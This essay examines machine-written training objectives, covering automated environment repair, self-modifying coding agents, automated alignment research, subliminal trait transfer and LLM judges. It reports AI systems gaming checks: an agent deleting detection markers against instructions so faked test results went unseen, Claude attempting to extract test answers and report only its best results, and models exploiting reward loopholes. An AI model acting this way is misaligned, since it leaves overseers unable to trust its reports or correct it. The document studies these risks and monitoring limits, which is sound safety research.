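Some systems revise objectives continuously, without a person approving each change. One is *Echoverse*, a July 2026 Microsoft Research project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues. They built imitation web applications, such as an email service and a bank, to train agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. AI agents do nearly all the construction. Some build the application and its tasks, while others test them, group the failures by cause, or make repairs. People supply the initial scenarios and supervise the process as a whole.

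If the task is to book a room, the checker compares the application's database before and after the attempt and asks a language model whether the change matches a reference. The language model never sees the agent's own account, so the agent can't pass by falsely claiming success. This is a strong external check on whether the booking exists, but it is weaker on side effects because the checker tolerates changes beyond the ones the task requires. An agent that marks an email as read and also stars it still passes. The same tolerance could presumably let through side effects that a user would mind much more.

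After each round of attempts, agents examine the failures and decide whether the model or the environment was at fault. The repairs can have large effects:

- In the lodging application, agents often couldn't set the number of guests, which blocked many bookings. A repair raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%.
- In a discussion forum, repairs to the interface and a faster page raised the number of solved tasks in one failing set from 0 to 36 out of 37.
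- In a chat application, the checker no longer matched the data. Correcting it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

Pandya and colleagues point out that human testers easily miss faults like the broken guest control, because a person sets the number without thinking about it. Automated review found problems in this case that people would probably have missed.

Such a loop could raise the pass rate by making tasks easier, so the researchers forbid repairs that reduce what a task requires. That rule protects the goal, but the loop is still aimed much more at finding checkers that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. The reviewing agents investigate failed attempts, so when a model passes by exploiting a loophole, nothing prompts a review and its attempt goes into the training data. All the repairs listed above turned failures into passes or made ungraded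 tasks gradable.

A model trained on the lodging application improved from 16.2% to 38.5% after two rounds of the loop. Each score comes from that round's own version of the application and tasks, so some of the gain may reflect easier or better-functioning tests. Better evidence that the environments taught useful skills comes from real websites that the researchers did not build, where a model trained on all twelve environments scored 71.5% on one benchmark, up from 66.5%.

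However, the experiments put little optimization pressure on the checkers. Most of the training consisted of imitating successful attempts by a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The one reinforcement learning run lasted about 50 steps and used finished environments. The experiments did not test whether the loop could repair loopholes as fast as a policy under strong optimization pressure could find them.

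### An agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent instead of the objective. It starts with a simple coding agent built on a fixed language model and lets it rewrite its own code. In each round, an agent studies logs of its past performance, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of itself. A coding benchmark scores the new version, which joins an archive if it can still edit code. Later rounds can build on any version in the archive, though the system favours those with high scores and few descendants.

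The first version of the agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50%. The improvement carried over to other language models and to a different benchmark. People kept control of the benchmark and the rules for choosing which versions to build on.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes faked tool use by writing out test results, with every test passed, when it had run no tests. To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. The score ran from 0 to 2.

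One version reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the records, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find and the model could go on inventing results. Another version scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. A system that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen the fake solution over the partial one. The detection code was hidden from the agent, and the researchers saw this kind of gaming more often when the agent could see it.

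People wrote the metric in this case, so this is another failure of a human-written objective. It is relevant to machine authorship because the agent could edit the markers that the detector relied on, which were in the agent's own code, even though it could not edit the detector itself. A check is only external if the evidence it uses is also external, and that gets harder to guarantee as machines edit more of the surrounding software. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

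The researchers caught the trick because the archive preserved every change and somebody read the winning one. This kind of review takes little time, because a search may produce 150 versions but a person needs to inspect only the few that the developer might use. Reviewers can't skip most training environments in the same way, because every environment used in training can affect the model.

### Whether automation can speed up repair as well

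A defender of machine-written objectives can reply that the tools that write faster can also find and fix problems faster. The most impressive evidence for this is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude worked without human direction to reduce ten alignment failures in other models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. It read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. The measure of success was

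share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. That comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. One of Claude's runs on deception included more than 150 attempts. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

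In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If repairs are this quick, developers could respond to a newly discovered problem in days.

Automated repair also needs checking. A monitoring agent read every method before Claude ran it. Claude Opus 4.8 later reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of the research and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Claude is known to cheat in such work by extracting the test answers from a remote server and reporting only its best results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its plans in its reasoning, but it warns that future models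 may not reveal theirs.

A 2.4% rate of attempted cheating is low enough for the work to be useful. But a laboratory running 100,000 such projects would see about 2,400 attempts, and a successful attempt could make a bad repair look good.

The experiment addresses only part of the worry about speed, because Claude repaired models and not the objectives that had trained them. Such repairs reduce the harm from each flaw that review misses, but not the number of flaws. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a developer who repairs a model and then trains it in flawed environments again may have to repeat the repair. The scores were also proxies, and a process that works by raising benchmark scores would not target a failure that no benchmark measures.

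### How fast AI research is moving

The gap between writing and checking could widen if AI is speeding up research in general, and the evidence for that differs between companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

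Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the overall improvement. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, based on a survey of 12 senior staff. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work, and a person checked every change before release. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points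 a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

That is an increase of about 30%, but it was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a modest one. The two companies may differ less than the headlines suggest, especially as they used different indices and periods. DeepMind's position has also shifted. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI's help in building new models for the company's faster progress in late November.

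Neither estimate measures how quickly companies write or check training objectives. The amount of code merged at Anthropic is a closer indication of the volume of work. Its contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but that each researcher probably gets more than twice as much done. The eightfold increase may be the relevant figure for reviewers, since people or machines have to check all of that code.

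Checking may not speed up as much as research, because some checks still need a person. If an automated system flags 10% of new environments and each warning takes a person an hour to resolve, 1,000 new environments a month require 100 hours of human work, and 10,000 require 1,000 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. A large company can easily hire six reviewers, but Anthropic's trouble in spring 2026 suggests that it is harder to expand the review before a backlog appears and to keep reviewers careful once most of the warnings they see are false.

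## Evidence on legibility: whether people can read and audit a machine-written objective

How long a reviewer needs to resolve a warning depends partly on whether a person can read the objective. People and machines both produce some objectives that are easy to read and others that are nearly impossible, so an objective's form affects its legibility more than its author does. A separate problem is that a language model acting as a judge can pass on preferences that nobody would find by reading its scores.

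### What an auditor can inspect

| Form of objective | What an auditor can read | What remains uncertain after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code with named components | Every term and its weight | What behaviour the terms favour in combination |
| Executable checker | The rule for accepting an answer | Whether the rule fits the task, and which tricks pass |
| Rubric in English | Each criterion and its points | How the judge model applies the criteria |
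| Reward model trained on human preferences | The comparisons that people labelled | What the network learned from them |
| Learned update rule | The code that trained the rule | How the rule turns rewards into learning |

The training objectives that language models write are mostly reward code, checkers and rubrics, which people can read. An auditor can read the human comparisons used to train a reward model, but they don't show how the model will score an answer unlike any of them. OpenAI had to compare the scores of many outputs to find the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, whereas anyone reading a program would notice a line that gave points for the word "goblin".

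Machine authorship sometimes improves legibility. For example, a machine-written checker is easier to audit than a reward model built from human labels. Shi and colleagues make this argument for EvoEnv, whose environments are code that anyone can inspect, whereas preference judgements are hidden.

That replacement works only for goals that a program can measure, and developers use reward models mainly for goals that a program can't measure, such as a helpful tone. For those goals, the machine-written alternatives are a rubric or an AI judge with no rubric. A rubric is only partly legible, because a criterion such as "responds with appropriate empathy" leaves nearly all of the interpretation to the judge, although one such as "advises emergency care" leaves little. A judge with no rubric is at least as opaque as a reward model, and it lacks the human labels that an auditor of a reward model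 could read.

Readers also find mistakes more easily than omissions. The model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* often left out when a model should refuse, though each criterion they did contain could look sensible. To notice the gap, a reader has to know what the rubric should have covered, which is also true of human-written rubrics.

### Readable code that is still wrong

A careful reader can spot the flaw in EvoEnv's sorting environment in a minute. The prompt doesn't specify an order, but the scorer accepts only ascending order, so a model that sorts from high to low follows the instruction and gets no reward. This flaw does little harm, because a policy would soon learn to sort in ascending order.

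Reward code is harder to judge by eye, because the effect of a term depends on its size. GPT-4 described one term in a Eureka reward as a penalty for fast spinning, but the formula barely penalised very fast spinning. A reader who trusted the description instead of trying a few speeds in the formula would have missed this. Even someone who understands every term may not foresee what the whole reward favours. Ma and colleagues calculated GPT-4's rewards and the experts' rewards during training, rather than reading the code, and found that the two often correlated only weakly.

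Developers sometimes give up legibility for accuracy. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, an openly available language model, describes changes to the benchmarks its developers used. One set of checks searched solutions for patterns that suggested a call to an outside AI service, which the rules forbade. The search wrongly flagged solutions that used OpenAI's software kit to reach a local model, so the developers had a language model inspect the solutions instead. They did the same for a check that could reject valid programs because of the software they imported.

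The new checks may well make fewer mistakes than the old ones, but nobody can work out exactly what they would flag by reading them, as a person could with the old checks. Although these checks scored a finished model, developers face the same trade-off between accuracy and legibility when they write checkers for training.

### A learned update rule

Machine authorship reduces legibility most clearly when a network replaces an equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write the rule that turns rewards into changes in the model. A simple version is

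change in weights ∝ (reward − expected reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

A reader can check the meaning of every part. Actions become more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse.

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced this kind of equation with a neural network. Each agent has a policy for choosing actions and also outputs lists of numbers that serve as predictions, but nobody decides what those numbers should predict. The network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards, and returns targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then adjusts towards those targets. The researchers trained the network by running many agents in many environments and changing the network so that the agents earned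 more reward. The resulting learning rule beat all existing rules on the standard benchmark of Atari games and also worked well on games it had not trained on.

Oh and colleagues found through experiments that an agent's predictions under the rule tend to change before notable events such as large rewards, and that the rule uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, as many hand-designed algorithms do. They needed experiments because reading the network's weights reveals almost nothing. The findings describe only part of what the rule learned, and they don't show what it will do in an unfamiliar environment. Since the weights are public, anyone can run more tests.

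The researchers judged the rule by how much reward the agents earned, so a badly distorted rule would have scored poorly. A subtle distortion, such as learning slightly faster from some kinds of reward than from others, could pass that test, and an auditor would be unlikely to find it by reading the rule.

### How well a model reviews machine-written code

Even if the code is readable, a person spending ten minutes on each of the 840 environments that EvoEnv accepted in one run would need 140 hours to read them all. Some are also complicated, such as one from the second half of the run that combines choosing a subset, cycles, common divisors and prime numbers in a single problem. Anthropic's experience with reviewers who dismissed valid warnings suggests that people can miss faults even when they look at everything.

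EvoEnv leaves the review to the model it is training, and Shi and colleagues audited those reviews. They gave GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, 79 environments that had passed all the mechanical tests, and it judged 35 of them (44%) to be buggy, so the mechanical tests alone were far from enough. They then had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the models from their main experiments, review the same environments.

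| Rule for rejecting an environment | Buggy, rejected | Buggy, accepted | Correct, rejected | Agreement with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single review finds a bug | 12 | 23 | 4 | 65.8% |
| All three reviews find a bug | 7 | 28 | 1 | 63.3% |
| At least two of three find a bug | 11 | 24 | 3 | 65.8% |
| At least one of three finds a bug | 30 | 4 | 5 | 88.6% |

The counts in the last row include 34 buggy environments instead of 35, a small inconsistency in the paper. EvoEnv uses the last rule, which accepts 44 environments, of which 4 (9%) are buggy. With a single review, 23 of the 63 accepted environments (37%) would be buggy.

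These counts are also relevant to the worry that a model keeps overlooking the same faults. If the rows describe the same three reviews, 19 of the 30 buggy environments that the model caught were flagged in only one review, and 7 in all three. Repeating the review helped a great deal because different attempts caught different faults. But the audit can't detect faults that GPT-5.4 also missed. Because there were so few buggy environments, the share that three reviews catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 95%.

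The small model reliably caught code that gave away the answer or used a quick method where the task required the best solution. It was less reliable when two parts of the program didn't match, for example when the generator set a number that the prompt never mentioned. Shi and colleagues did not separately count the bugs a policy could exploit, or measure how many bugs human reviewers would have caught.

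### Whether a model recognises its own exploits

A model trained on an objective could help auditors by reporting the loopholes it finds, if it recognises them as loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with simulations of 32 real regulations, leaving out amendments that had later closed loopholes. They trained a language model to score well under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. On average, the model's strategies matched 61% of the missing amendments.

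One simulation rewarded travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. The model recommended "hidden city" tickets, in which the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage and keeping these bookings off frequent flyer accounts, which would make this harder for the airline to detect.

When the researchers asked the model to critique its own strategies, it flagged an average of only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, and the rate varied widely between subject areas. It did well when a strategy raised an obvious legal or ethical issue but often missed loopholes that arose from vague procedures or from several rules interacting.

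People wrote the original regulations, so this result doesn't show that machine-written objectives are harder to audit, but it does show that developers can't rely on a policy to report its own exploits. METR found the opposite with o3, which acknowledged every time that its cheating plan went against the user's intention. The results may differ because a programming task usually has an obvious purpose, while the purpose of a regulation is often unclear. People also found these cases difficult. Two annotators agreed on only 83% of the pairs when judging whether a strategy exploited the loophole that a particular amendment had closed.

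The experiment also suggests that developers can audit an objective nobody can read by training a disposable model on it and inspecting the behaviour that scores best. This works for a program, a rubric or a network, whoever wrote it, but it requires a training run and finds only some of the loopholes. Repairs also need checking, because when Liu and colleagues added a rule against each loophole the model found, its later strategies often used the same mechanism while complying with the new wording.

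### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a problem that reading cannot solve. A language model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
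2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Students trained this way sometimes say that they love cats, yet an auditor who read all the training data would find only numbers.

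The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small add-on to them. In a test with wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. This required the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the share was only 12.9%. The effect was also weak or absent when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Cloud and colleagues, however, found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models using the company's training service. The service's method is not public, so it is unclear whether LoRA is essential.

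The teacher and student usually also need to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's preference for cats changes the numbers it generates in ways that depend on arbitrary details of its weights, and that only a student with very similar weights links those changes back to cats. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an exception, a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures.

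### Hidden preferences in a judge's scores

A judge writes none of the text that the student learns from, which might seem to close this channel. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that it doesn't always. In their experiment, a neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a copy of the same model acted as judge. For each list c, the researchers calculated how much more likely the judge found it when a prompt told the judge to love a certain animal:

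Δs = log p(c | animal prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

They labelled the list with the highest Δs as preferred and the one with the lowest as dispreferred. They then trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The student with the normal labels showed the stronger preference for the animal on 82% of test questions about cats and 96% about lions, but only 52% about pandas. If the labels had carried no information about the animal, the figure should have been about 50%.

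The method deliberately selects the lists on which the animal prompt makes the most difference, which is not how developers normally choose labels. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two lists, which is closer to normal practice, the effect was weak and inconsistent, and for cats it went in the wrong direction.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and two small models of 1 to 2 billion weights. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the same base model as the student, but with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the likelihood the judge assigned to each list. Every student had a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, animals and type of list, the twins' preferences reliably moved apart in line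 with their judges' preferences. The effect disappeared in the two combinations where both twins received the average of the two judges' scores, which is good evidence that the difference between the judges caused it.

The judges' preferences showed up in trivial features of the lists. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. A judge told to hate the animal kept much of the same number bias, so mentioning the animal mattered more than the attitude towards it.

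These effects were small. A fairly typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% between the twins, and students rarely named a different animal as a result. Kim and Choi then tested less benign preferences, for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. A judge that preferred harshness shifted one student's description of itself towards harshness, even though the student had written only numbers or meaningless words during training. Six of the 12 combinations showed a reliable shift at the end of training, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference.

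Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge was a larger model or came from the other model family. Rewording the judge's prompt could also remove an effect. Small effects may have gone undetected, but using a judge from a different family seems to be a useful precaution. The reward was only the probability that the judge assigned to the text, not a considered verdict. For this reason, and because judges that chose between two lists produced weak results, it is unclear how much an ordinary AI judge would pass on.

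A different judge may not help against someone who deliberately plants a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that searches preference data for the pairs that best fit a hidden prompt. Training on those pairs can transfer the trait to different models. The paper also offers a defence called SALVE, which recovers a prompt that reflects the hidden trait. An auditor model then reads the prompt and predicts how the trained model's behaviour might have changed.

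This is one of the few risks in the debate with no close human counterpart. People's preferences also affect their labels, but a student model doesn't share its starting weights with a human labeler. The risk is greatest when a model judges a copy of itself. Exact checkers leave much less room for the effect. For example, a sorting checker gives every correct answer a score of 1, whatever the model that wrote the checker prefers. That model's preferences could still influence which tasks it writes, but none of these experiments tested that.

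### A writer's own aims

Subliminal learning requires no intention, but a model with aims of its own could in principle deliberately write an objective that trains later models to share those aims. It would need to have a preference about how those models turn out, act on that preference while writing the objective, and get the objective past review.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. OpenAI has also seen elaborate reasoning about training and evaluation in a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. In some scenarios, the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

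Apollo's report concerns how GLM-5.3 behaved as the policy, not as the author of a reward, so none of this is evidence of a model corrupting an objective it wrote. But developers are starting to give AI both roles. According to Baseten, a company that offers access to GLM-5.3, AI agents turned patterns from real work into training environments for the model. If its developers use GLM-5.3 the same way for its successor, a model that sometimes reasons about later models will be writing a later model's training environments.

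How easily a model could hide an aim in an objective depends on the objective's form. A model that planted a loophole in a short checker would have to hide it from everyone who reads or tests the code. A slight preference in a judge's scores would be much harder to notice, because no line of text contains it.

Human authors have interests and blind spots too. A contractor who earns a fixed price per task has a reason to write the least demanding check the client will accept, and an employee may reward political or cultural assumptions without noticing them. The number of independent authors may matter more. Suppose each author's tasks lean in a random direction on some question, with a typical size of 1. The overall leaning is then typically 1 if one model writes everything, but 1/√100, or 0.1, if 100 people with unrelated leanings write equal shares.

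The leanings of people who share a background or follow the same instructions would cancel out less than this. A leaning that one model repeats across thousands of environments is also easier to detect than 100 different ones, because an auditor can look for the pattern across many environments. Kim and Choi propose a similar test for judges before training starts, by telling the judge to love a disposition, then its opposite, and measuring how its scores for the student's own outputs change. The test covers only the dispositions somebody thinks to name.
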